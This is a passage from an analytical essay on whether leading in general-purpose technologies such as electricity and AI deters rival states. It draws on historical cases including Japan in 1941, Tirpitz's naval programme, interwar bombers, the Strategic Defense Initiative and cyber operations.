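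The American case is harder for the leading-sector account to explain. By 1914 the United States had overtaken Britain in productivity, yet Germany dominated the most advanced chemical industry, making more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. Ding explains the American rise through interchangeable manufacture, the use of specialised machine tools to make identical parts. The method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers to apply it. Electricity came too late to explain the American lead, although it later extended that lead.

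In the late 1980s Japanese firms had about half the world market for semiconductors, and many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake their own, but it did not. Ding argues that Japan dominated the leading sector, but that the United States used computers in a wider range of industries and trained far more people to program them.

Three cases can't settle the matter, and each has other explanations. Japan's property and stock markets crashed in the early 1990s, which would have hurt its economy whatever its firms did with computers. Researchers also have some freedom in choosing which technology counts. Most lists of general-purpose technologies include steam, electricity and computers, but Ding's British and American cases depend on machinery and interchangeable parts. In a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding says he asked how technology would have produced British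 economic leadership if it was the driving force, and did not set out to explain Britain's rise completely. The outcome he measures is economic leadership, which does not by itself show that rivals were deterred.

### Why factories took forty years to gain from electricity

The best-known evidence for slow adoption comes from the economic historian Paul David (1990), who compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and only 8 per cent of those in towns. Factories adopted electricity just as slowly. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, cite the historian Warren Devine's estimate that electric motors supplied just under 5 per cent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. The large productivity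 gains came only in the 1920s.

The delay had a physical cause. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines to suit the belts, as History News Network explains in retelling David's argument. The first factories to electrify often kept this layout and just replaced the engine with a big motor, which saved little energy.

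The larger savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then spread the work over a single floor, arrange the machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and stop one without stopping the rest. Without heavy overhead shafts, the building could be lighter and cheaper. But these changes usually required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still made money had good reason to wait. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the sharp acceleration in American manufacturing after the First World War to this new kind of factory, which saved capital as well as labour.

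Some factory owners might have gained from electricity sooner but could not adopt it. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) uses records of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and finds large productivity gains at those that adopted electricity. It cites finance and infrastructure to explain why many others did not. A factory with no power line nearby, or no bank willing to lend, stayed with steam or water. The size of the national benefit is less certain. Ding and Dafoe note that a study of five industrial countries by Ristuccia and Solomou questioned whether electricity use brought the expected productivity gains, though later work based on patents found a general boost.

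### What electricity did for armies and navies

Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces much as they change economies, with broad effects that arrive late, many of them through civilian industry. They therefore predict that the benefits will go to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology.

Electricity had so many uses that its effects were very hard to foresee. In the 1890s popular writers expected electric rays to destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who spent his career promoting electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. Electricity instead improved dozens of ordinary tasks. Searchlights protected forts at night, telephones connected headquarters to the front, and electrical instruments let one officer aim and fire all of a battleship's heavy guns together. By the First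 World War, British radio intelligence could follow German movements at sea.

These changes took as long as the ones in factories. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but in 1914 only about half its battle fleet had director firing, which fired a ship's guns together from a single trigger. American warships could have used radio from 1899, but the navy took about 15 years to adopt it fully. Captains had been in full control of their ships once they left port, and many disliked a device that let an admiral on shore give them orders. Radar, perhaps the most important military use, was based on a discovery made in 1888 but became decisive only in the Second World War.

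The indirect effect may have been larger. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war began in 1914, and four years later its factories were making about 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity with much of this capacity for mass production in both world wars.

To test the prediction about industry, they compare Britain with Russia, whose army tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained specialists and was a major buyer of electrical equipment. Russian naval mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported parts such as high-voltage transformers, and the war interrupted these imports. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. Russian commanders sent orders by radio without proper encryption, and the Germans listened in and took 100,000 prisoners.

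Russia was poorer than Britain in almost every way, so the comparison could simply reflect general backwardness. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which were new at the same time but had few civilian uses. Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war. This makes their explanation more plausible, but it doesn't fit Germany well, which had a far larger electrical industry than Britain in 1914 and was still worse at intercepting and reading enemy signals. The Anglo-German comparison suggests that a strong industry is not enough for an armed force to make full use of such a technology, though it may be necessary.

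### Horowitz on money and organisation

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) offers a reason why countries with similar industries can differ so much in adopting military innovations. He argues that adoption depends on whether a state can meet an innovation's financial and organisational demands. Money matters most when the equipment is expensive and has no civilian market to bring down its price. The organisational changes include new training, new career paths and sometimes a new idea of what the service is for.

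Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both money and reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan made the best use of carriers because their navies learned to use the aircraft as a main striking force. Germany began building a carrier but never finished it. Nuclear weapons cost even more, but in Horowitz's account they required less reorganisation, so rich states could acquire them by spending enough. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not take it up, while younger groups with fewer settled habits did.

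If an innovation is cheap but disruptive, the leading power can lose ground to a newcomer with fewer established practices to change. Horowitz raised this possibility for AI in 2018, suggesting that military algorithms could spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States and its rivals if they remain similar to civilian ones. He added that costly computing might keep poorer countries out. Ding and Dafoe think those who expect AI to narrow the gap mistake buying a technology for adopting it. An army with access to a good language model may still lack the people to adapt it to many different tasks, just as buying one dynamo does not electrify an army. On either view, the leading power still has work to do after the invention and no reason to rely on being first.

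### Japan in 1941

By 1941 the United States had the most productive industrial economy in the world. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) puts its industrial advantage over Japan at ten to one. If economic strength deterred by itself, Japan should have been among the easiest countries to deter. American leaders thought the advantage made the outcome of a war obvious. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, said that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from an attack.

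Japanese leaders knew that the United States had far greater industrial capacity. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the main fleet, told colleagues that anyone who had seen Detroit's car factories and the Texas oil fields knew Japan could not win a naval race. The chief of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, expected the Americans to drag out the war and use their superior industry. A paper for the imperial conference of 6 September conceded that it was almost impossible to expect an American surrender. In November the army chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, warned that the gap in air power would keep growing. Japan attacked even though the condition of visibility was met about as fully as it ever is.

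One reason is that holding back had become very harmful to Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He meant to let some oil through, because he thought a complete cut-off would drive Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies. Officials at the State Department and the Treasury then refused every licence, and Roosevelt did not overrule them. Japan lost about 80 per cent of its oil supply and had stocks for 18 to 24 months of normal use. The United States was trying to deter a move south, but it also required Japan to leave China and Indochina to get the oil back. Forcing a country to give up conquests it has already made is compellence, and the American terms gave Japan's leaders little assurance that they would be safe if they complied.

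Waiting would also weaken Japan's position. Its navy had about 70 per cent of American tonnage in late 1941, but Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, because Congress had voted in 1940 to expand the American fleet by 70 per cent. Suppose they saw a 20 per cent chance of fighting to a settlement worth 10 to them, and an 80 per cent chance of a defeat worth −50. War was then worth 2 − 40 = −38, far worse than an ordinary peace but still better than surrendering the empire, if they valued that at −45. If a year's delay cut the chance of a settlement to 5 per cent, war would be worth only 0.5 − 47.5 = −47, and surrender would be the better choice. The values are invented, but the example illustrates how investment meant to strengthen a deterrent can hasten an attack when the rival can foresee the buildup and the ships are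 not yet built.

The last reason was doubt about American resolve. Japan's leaders, who did not expect to conquer the United States, hoped to take Southeast Asia, fortify the islands around it and inflict such heavy losses at each one that the Americans would settle. Many also believed that Americans were too comfortable and divided to endure a long war. They accepted that the United States could build the ships but doubted that it would keep sending them. The case fits poorly with Mearsheimer's finding that leaders usually hold back when they foresee a war of attrition, because Nagano foresaw one and Japan still attacked.

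America's latent industrial power had failed to prevent the war, but it decided the outcome. As Yamamoto had feared, American industry far outproduced Japan's. The United States built 8,812 naval vessels during the war to Japan's 589, and in 1944 it made 37,500 combat aircraft to Japan's 8,300.

Japan treated the Soviet Union differently. In July 1941, with Germany advancing on Moscow, Japanese leaders considered attacking Siberia but postponed the decision. Soviet tanks and artillery had crushed a Japanese force at Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border, two years earlier. That defeat may have influenced Japanese leaders more than forecasts of American industrial output did. But Siberia also lacked the oil Japan needed, so the case is only suggestive.

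An advantage from wide use of AI would also be latent power. It might make an economy richer and its weapons factories faster, but a rival planning a short war would look at the forces it would face in the first weeks. Huth and Russett found that the local military balance mattered more than the overall one, which supports the same caution. A state that tries to widen its lead by cutting off a rival's supplies, as American chip controls do, should consider whether the rival will think its prospects are better now than later. The parallel with Japan is loose because, unlike a shortage of oil, a shortage of advanced chips does not stop a navy from sailing.

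### Whether AI will be as slow as electricity

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, the slow period could last until around the 2050s, though they acknowledge that later technologies may have spread faster than earlier ones. The obvious objection is that AI could spread faster than electricity did because it doesn't need new power lines to each factory. A company can start using a model in an afternoon, and each new version reaches existing customers almost at once.

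Recent figures give the objection some support. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, use a Census Bureau question to track the share of American firms using AI, which rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. That is about 6 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 2.5 for electric motors between 1899 and 1919. But a firm counts as using AI if one department does, whereas the figure for motors is their share of all the power in manufacturing, which comes closer to measuring how deeply factories had changed.

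In depth of use, AI looks more like electricity in its early years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Writing code faster seems to have moved the delay to another stage, such as testing or deciding what to build, much as factories that installed electric motors but kept their old belts gained little.

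A more serious objection is that AI might improve itself, which dynamos could not do. AI companies already use their models for research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If such systems soon do most research, the decades between invention and use could shrink, and a lead in invention would matter more than Ding's theory allows.

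So far the faster work has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of capability. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The index could be slow to reflect a change that began only this spring. But there are also signs of bottlenecks in the research itself. Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI gave its agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

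Ding's argument would still partly hold even if research agents became much better. The agents could supply some of the engineering skill that he thinks countries lack, and perhaps redesign a company's work around AI, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. They could less easily settle disputes over who gives the orders, which were part of the reason for the American navy's 15-year delay with radio. Armed forces that adopt AI will have to decide which of their officers' decisions to hand over to it.

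## Costly programmes that did not deter as planned

The atomic bomb, the missile submarine and the guided weapon are popular precedents for AI because many people think they worked. But governments have also spent heavily on weapons that did not restrain a rival as planned. Germany built a battle fleet before 1914 to restrain Britain, Britain built bombers in the 1930s to restrain Germany, and in the 1980s the United States began work on a defence against Soviet missiles. Sceptics argue that anyone who leaves out such programmes will overestimate how often investment deters rivals.

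### Remembering three programmes out of ten

Suppose governments launched ten expensive programmes to deter rivals, and three of them seem to have worked. The success rate is 30 per cent, but analysts who remember only those three will find that heavy spending led to deterrence every time.

The three successes also can't show why they succeeded. Suppose their weapons could all survive an attack. If the weapons in the seven failures could survive one too, survivability explains nothing. It would matter a great deal if the ten cases looked like this:

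| | Deterred | Did not deter |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons could survive an attack | 3 | 1 |
| Weapons could not survive an attack | 0 | 6 |

Among the programmes covered here, three-quarters of those with survivable weapons deterred rivals as planned, and none of the others did. A study that left out the failures would miss this difference.

Social scientists call this mistake selection on the outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes revisited three well-known studies that had examined only cases where the outcome they sought to explain had occurred. When she tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, she reached a different conclusion each time. For example, studies of fast-growing Asian economies had suggested that repressing trade unions helped growth, but the link largely disappeared when she included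 other developing countries.

Counting failures can mislead as well. Fearon (2002) points out that a crisis begins only because someone chose to start it. A government that challenges a rival it already expects to fight must want the prize very badly, so even a credible threat may not stop it. Such a failure is weak evidence that the defender's weapons were poor. The German, British and American programmes can show how an expensive deterrent fails, but cases picked because they failed cannot show how often this happens.

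### Tirpitz's battle fleet

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took over Germany's Imperial Naval Office in 1897. The German parliament passed his first Navy Law in 1898, for a fleet of 19 battleships, and a second in 1900 that doubled the number to 38. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, writes that the fleet was meant to deter Britain from attacking and also to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world empire, which is compellence.

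Tirpitz thought he could deter Britain with a smaller fleet than Britain's. He wanted two capital ships, the largest warships, for every three British ones. According to what became known as his risk theory, Britain might beat this fleet but would lose so many ships that France or Russia could then challenge it. For example, if Britain had 30 ships and lost one for each of the 20 German ships it sank, it would have 10 left to face everyone else.

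His officials considered attacking British merchant ships instead. In a draft memo of February 1900, reproduced in the online archive GHDI's *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), they recognised that maritime trade was Britain's weak point. But they thought German cruisers could not attack that trade because Britain was too far ahead in overseas bases and ships.

The risk theory depended on Britain still having other enemies when the German fleet was ready. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and in between, Japan destroyed most of Russia's fleet. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* notes that British admirals had expected a great battle with France in the 1880s. By 1912 Britain and France were coordinating their fleets.

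Britain also built more ships. HMS Dreadnought, completed in 1906, had ten heavy guns where most earlier battleships had four, and its turbine engines made it faster. It outclassed every older battleship, and Britain had many more of those than Germany, so the new design let Germany compete from a more even start. In 1906 Germany planned to build three large ships a year, and in 1908 it raised this to four. In 1909, amid suspicion that Germany was secretly building even faster, the British government agreed to order eight in one year. It raised taxes to pay for them, while the German government struggled to find new revenue.

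When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, only four short of the 30 that Tirpitz's ratio required. The diplomatic failure was larger, because Britain had France and Russia on its side and could accept losing ships. The risk that Tirpitz had counted on was mostly gone.

Fear of the German fleet is unlikely to have been the main reason for the agreement of 1904, because, according to Bönker, concerns about France and Russia influenced British naval policy more than concerns about Germany did until well after 1906. Fear of the fleet better explains the naval cooperation of 1912. Bönker also does not think that the naval race caused the war, though the distrust it created left less room for diplomacy.

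The fleet failed on effect because it could not do Britain enough harm. During the war, Britain blockaded Germany from a distance, and most of the German battleships spent most of their time in port. The fleet also failed on restraint, because Germany meant to use it to extract concessions, and so Britain had little reason to expect that Germany would leave Britain alone once the fleet was complete. The fleet's visibility was excellent, but this helped Britain, because the Navy Laws set out the fleet's size years in advance and Britain could plan to build a larger one.

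### Bombers and the fear of bombers

Quester's *Deterrence Before Hiroshima* (1966) traces the idea of deterrence by air attack from 1899 to the Second World War. In a review, the historian Michael Howard observed that British writers were already debating in 1914 whether to attack an enemy's forces or the things its society valued. He was also struck by how little serious analysis supported people's assumptions about bombing.

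Overy (1992) reports in *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939* that in 1936 the Air Staff told Britain's defence planners to expect 20,000 casualties in London on the first day of an air attack and 150,000 within a week. Officials generally assumed about 50 casualties per ton of bombs, a figure based on a small number of raids in the First World War. Many also expected panic, and some expected revolution.

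After talks on banning bombers failed in 1934, the British government aimed for parity with any air force that could reach London, hoping that Germany would fear retaliation. Annual spending on the Royal Air Force (RAF) rose from about £17 million in 1933 to about £134 million in 1938. By then the RAF wanted clear superiority instead of parity. That year the head of Bomber Command claimed that 300 medium bombers could paralyse the heavy industry of the Ruhr in two weeks.

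Germany exaggerated the strength of its air force, the Luftwaffe. In March 1935 Hitler falsely told British ministers that it had already caught up with the RAF, which gave Britain another reason to build more aircraft. In August 1938 German officers staged a tour to impress General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, who came home predicting that his force would last about two weeks in a war.

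A month later Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Fear of bombing influenced the British and French prime ministers, Neville Chamberlain and Édouard Daladier, who agreed at Munich to let Hitler have the territory. General Edmund Ironside wrote in his diary that exposing Britain to German air attack would be suicide. But Overy says both governments would have gone to war if Germany had seized the territory by force. The bluff seems to have made a concession easier to justify, but not to have been enough to produce one by itself.

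The Luftwaffe could not have carried out the attack that Chamberlain feared. Its medium bombers could not reach northern England until 1939, and even then its own studies found it incapable of a serious bombing campaign against Britain. Overy describes it as mainly a force for supporting armies. *The Luftwaffe*, by the historian Williamson Murray, points out that many senior German air officers nevertheless believed in strategic bombing. Like air strategists elsewhere, they overestimated what it could do.

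The British and German air forces both failed to deter in September 1939. Hitler invaded Poland despite the RAF, and Britain and France declared war despite the Luftwaffe. Overy thinks Hitler expected the fear of German bombers, together with his pact with the Soviet Union, to keep Britain and France out of the war. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, writes that Hitler expected them to fight but to make peace once he had beaten Poland. On either account, British bombers had little influence on his decision.

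Britain's bomber force was neither an effective nor a credible deterrent. Its aircraft could not fly far into Germany or find their targets reliably, and Hitler knew they were weak. Chamberlain told Parliament in April 1939 that deliberately bombing civilians was against international law. His position was honourable, and voters would probably have disliked an open threat to burn German cities, but it made retaliation less believable. Bomber Command followed his restrictions until Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940.

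The first day of heavy bombing in London, 7 September 1940, killed about 430 people and seriously injured some 1,600, roughly a tenth of the casualties the Air Staff had predicted. Over the next eight months German bombing killed more than 40,000 people in Britain, but the government did not fall and the factories kept working.

Poison gas was the exception, and Overy considers it the one clear case of deterrence working between the major powers. Germany had a lead in nerve gases but did not know it, because its intelligence services wrongly assumed that Western countries had built up larger stocks. Partly because of this mistake, each side thought the other could retaliate in kind, and neither used gas against the other's cities.

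### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, funded research on lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them for use in space. It cost about $30 billion before the Clinton administration ended it in 1993.

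Reagan presented the shield as protection for everyone, but Soviet leaders thought it would help the United States strike first. If the Soviet Union launched 8,000 warheads and the shield stopped 90 per cent of them, 800 would get through, more than enough to destroy the United States. But if an American first strike left the Soviet Union with only 400, just 40 would get through. American analysts reasoned similarly about Soviet defences, judging in an intelligence estimate that Moscow would not trust them against a full attack but would value them against a weakened one.

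Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that for years writers argued about SDI almost entirely from American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. These papers show that the Soviet Union responded in two stages.

Soviet weapons designers first used SDI as a reason to ask for money. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based defences and one on space weapons. They were meant to provide the technical basis for a multi-layered shield by 1995, in case the country decided to build one. But most of the projects already existed, and the designers had added almost every Soviet space programme to the package, including the Mir space station. One showpiece was Skif-DM, a test craft for a space-based laser weapon. The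 government cancelled its weapons experiments because they would have embarrassed Soviet negotiators, and a software error kept the craft from reaching orbit when it was launched in May 1987.

Soviet scientists had concluded by then that working prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan refused to limit SDI and a deal on deep cuts in nuclear weapons collapsed, the leadership asked for ways to defeat a shield. The plans it approved in 1987 included:

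- faster-burning engines, which would give a defence less time to hit a rising missile
- rotating missiles with heat-absorbing coatings, to protect them against lasers
- decoys and manoeuvring warheads
- interceptors to destroy the satellites in the shield.

One Soviet design study fitted a large missile with eight separate second stages, so that a defence would face many targets within minutes of launch. Such countermeasures mostly used proven technology and were relatively cheap. Podvig argues that having them ready gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms cuts without first stopping SDI. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles and placed no limits on SDI.

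Supporters claim that SDI helped end the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas argues in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that it played some role, but he was SDI's first chief scientist and is hardly neutral. The notes of Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev are better evidence. According to them, Gorbachev warned colleagues shortly before the Reykjavik summit that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities.

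But Gorbachev was talking about the arms race in general, and Podvig found no sign that SDI or the Soviet response to it added much to the burden on the Soviet economy. Few of the Soviet projects were new, and most never went beyond plans on paper. The Soviet Union also did not offer significant concessions to restart negotiations in 1984. Podvig concludes that SDI made arms control harder, since Soviet leaders would not cut their missiles until they knew they could defeat a shield. The Kataev papers come from inside the defence industry, so they are a better guide to weapons programmes than to Gorbachev's private fears. SDI may have made him more eager to end the arms race, but the claim that it forced him to end it is poorly supported.

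SDI had no deterrent effect because the United States never had a working shield. In 1985 Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, said that defences must be cheaper to add than the weapons needed to overcome them. If it costs $3 million to stop one more warhead and $1 million to add one, the attacker can afford to overwhelm the defence. SDI also offered the Soviet Union little in return for restraint, because it would have lost its ability to retaliate even if it left the United States alone. Soviet leaders paid for better large missiles, although some of SDI's supporters had hoped they would give them up. In 2004 Russia tested a gliding warhead that dated from this work and presented it as an answer to new American missile defences.

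### What the failures produced

Defenders of strategic investment can reply that these programmes were badly designed, and that better ones might have deterred. Britain's record supports them, because its investment in denial worked after its investment in deterrence by punishment had failed. From 1937 its government moved money from bombers to fighters, over the RAF's objections. Thomas Inskip, the minister responsible for coordinating defence, said the aim was to stop Germany from knocking Britain out. In the summer of 1940 those fighters, guided by radar, held off the Luftwaffe, and Hitler postponed his invasion indefinitely.

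The other programmes also provided useful lessons. In 1917 German submarines did far more damage to British trade than Tirpitz's battleships ever had, so his officials had been right that trade was Britain's weak point. SDI research contributed to interceptors that American forces later used against shorter-range missiles. Overy sees the interwar bomber as the beginning of nuclear deterrence, because the theories and heavy bombers of the 1930s already existed when the atomic bomb arrived.

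This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that investment never deters. It is less help to a government choosing a programme now, because anyone can use it to explain a failure after the fact. Such a government needs to spot the faults in time, and in these cases some people did. Bönker says that clear-headed observers in both countries realised almost immediately that Germany would lose the naval race. German officers doubted that bombing alone could win a war, and Soviet and American scientists questioned beam weapons soon after Reagan's speech. But critics are sometimes wrong, as the Air Force officers who doubted the F-117 were.

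### AI plans with the same faults

Most historical comparisons in the AI debate are with more famous races. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the American government for treating AI like the space race and the nuclear build-up, as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Ferguson takes his parallels from the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s. The Center for Maritime Strategy does use Tirpitz's fleet as a warning, but about Chinese missiles and warships rather than AI. It compares China's threat to American aircraft carriers with Tirpitz's risk theory, and says that Germany's fleet won no concessions and encouraged Britain to settle its quarrels with other powers.

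Aschenbrenner's plan, like Tirpitz's, would use one build-up both to deter an attack and to extract a settlement, which makes it hard to convince a rival that it will be safe if it holds back. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* warns that an American effort to build decisive AI could lead China to start a similar project or, in extreme circumstances, to strike first. Britain responded to Germany in 1909 with a build-up of its own, though German leaders feared that it would strike first.

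The Anglo-German naval race offers evidence both for and against American investment in AI. The United States today resembles Britain more than Germany because it is the established power with the lead. Britain kept its lead by spending more, and its navy was a great advantage once war began. But naval superiority did not stop Germany from invading Belgium and France in 1914, and a lead in AI might do as little to deter a rival planning a quick war on land.

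SDI bears more directly on the fear behind MAIM, that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja include advanced anti-missile technology among the weapons it might produce. Soviet leaders had a similar fear in the 1980s, but they did not attack American laboratories. After some expensive imitation, they settled on cheap countermeasures. A rival that feared an AI-designed missile defence might also settle on countermeasures if it had time. Soviet planners expected to have until the mid-1990s, but Aschenbrenner expects decades of military progress within a few years.

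Like the Air Staff's forecast, his extrapolates from limited experience to a kind of war that nobody has fought. The Air Staff's figure for the first day was about ten times too high. Such an error can help a bluffer, as Hitler found in 1938, but the country with the supposed advantage can't rely on it for long.

Jervis finds another fault in Britain's 1930s debate over how to deter Hitler, one that money cannot fix. Inskip argued that a stable economy would deter him, while Winston Churchill wanted a large army. Neither side tried hard enough to learn how Hitler judged British strength. Jervis thinks every government should have an office to reconstruct how its rivals see the world. On AI, such an office would first need to find out what Chinese leaders think an American lead could do to them.

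## Cyber capabilities as the closest software precedent

Cyber capabilities, the code and trained people that let a government break into foreign computers, are the precedent most like AI because they too are mostly software. They are much harder for a rival to assess than battleships, bombers and missiles, which can be counted. States have spent heavily on them for two decades and use them every day for spying, theft and sabotage, but have deterred little with them. If the same is true of AI, governments that invest in it will use it constantly, but it will do little to make rivals hold back.

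### Why hacking makes a weak threat

Demonstrating a cyber capability can make it less effective, whereas a nuclear test leaves the bomb as dangerous as before. A cyber capability often depends on a single flaw in a particular program, and a demonstration helps the rival find and repair that flaw. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly exploited for years. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool. Many organisations had still not installed the repair by May, when North Korean hackers used the same flaw to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A known flaw therefore loses value quickly but unevenly, because some organisations install the repair later than others. Cyber capabilities also have an unusual kind of survivability, since no missile strike could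 destroy every copy of the code but a routine software update can make it useless.

The victim also has to work out who attacked. Russian military hackers released NotPetya in June 2017, and it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, causing damage that the White House later put at about $10 billion. The American and British governments did not publicly blame Russia until the following February. Such a delay makes the threat of retaliation less credible, because an attacker may hope to escape blame or expect anger to fade. But the political scientist Joseph Nye (2015) argues that attribution is a matter of degree and is often good enough for deterrence. In 2014, for example, the United States took less than a month to blame North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures.

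A larger problem is that most cyberattacks do too little harm to justify serious retaliation. Suppose an attack is worth pV − rC to the attacker, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success, r is the chance of retaliation and C is the harm retaliation would do. Suppose also that the victim has a 90 per cent chance of identifying the attacker. If the victim would retaliate against an identified data thief only 10 per cent of the time, r is 0.09. With V at 3, p at 0.8 and C at 10, the theft is worth 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5. If the victim would retaliate 70 per cent of the time against an identified attacker who caused a national blackout, r is 0.63. With V at 10, p at 0.5 and C at 50, the blackout is worth 5 − 31.5 = −26.5. The attacker therefore expects to gain from the theft and lose from the blackout, even though the chance of being identified is the same.

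Finally, many actors can hack, including criminals and groups that sometimes work for a government. So a government that wants to comply with a threat may be unable to stop every hacker on its territory, or to prove that it tried. States also spy on rivals that are behaving well, so complying does little to protect a rival from intrusion.

### The American change of approach in 2018

In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued that the United States should stop relying on deterrence and on agreed norms of behaviour. Fischerkeller works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, and Harknett is a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati. They gave a fuller account in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018).

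They reason that connected networks put rivals in constant contact, whereas armies usually meet only in war. Software and equipment also change all the time, so new flaws keep appearing and no advantage lasts. Each intrusion may be minor, but the gains add up. North Korea, for instance, has stolen money online to pay for its missile and nuclear programmes, which Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, describe as undermining American missile defences. A state that waits for an attack serious enough to punish would let such gains accumulate. So they think it should continuously look for its rivals' hackers, disrupt them and repair its own weaknesses before the hackers can exploit them.

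The US military's Cyber Command adopted this approach in April 2018 and called it persistent engagement. The Pentagon's strategy that year similarly called for "defending forward", or acting as close as possible to the source of an attack. In August, President Trump gave the military more freedom to launch cyber operations by replacing a 2012 directive from President Obama that had required careful review by several agencies.

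Official documents did not separate persistent engagement from deterrence as clearly as the theory did. Cyber Command said in its own vision statement that its operations would help deter aggression. Fischerkeller and colleagues insist that persistent engagement is an alternative to a deterrence strategy, although years of operations might deter rivals somewhat as a by-product. Persistent engagement also leaves out restraint by design, since American operators keep acting against rivals whether or not those rivals have just attacked.

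Cyber Command expected its approach to make adversaries shift resources to defence and attack less. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, see no obvious reduction in attacks after eight years. Jason Healey helped create the first American military cyber command in 1998, and Jack Snyder is a scholar of international relations. They accept that secret operations may have stopped particular campaigns. The operations may also have slowed the growth in attacks, but that would be a more modest achievement than the stability Cyber Command promised.

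### How often operations win concessions

The best-known count, *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019), covers 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 148 were espionage, 89 were disruptions such as flooding a website with traffic, and 35 were attempts to damage or destroy part of a target's networks. Only 11 (4 per cent) seem to have produced even a temporary political concession. All 11 also involved other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats.

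The 4 per cent figure somewhat understates how well cyber operations work, because it includes espionage, and most espionage seeks information rather than a concession. But even if all 11 successes came from the 124 non-espionage operations, the rate would be only about 9 per cent. The data also leave out undiscovered operations. And because concessions are evidence of compellence, the count leaves out attacks that states decided against for fear of a cyber response.

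The retaliation figures are more useful for that question. About a third of the operations drew a cyber response within a year, and most of those responses were minor. This record gives an attacker little reason to fear cyber retaliation. An article in War on the Rocks compares most state behaviour in cyberspace to a fait accompli, in which a state takes a limited gain and leaves the victim to decide whether to contest it.

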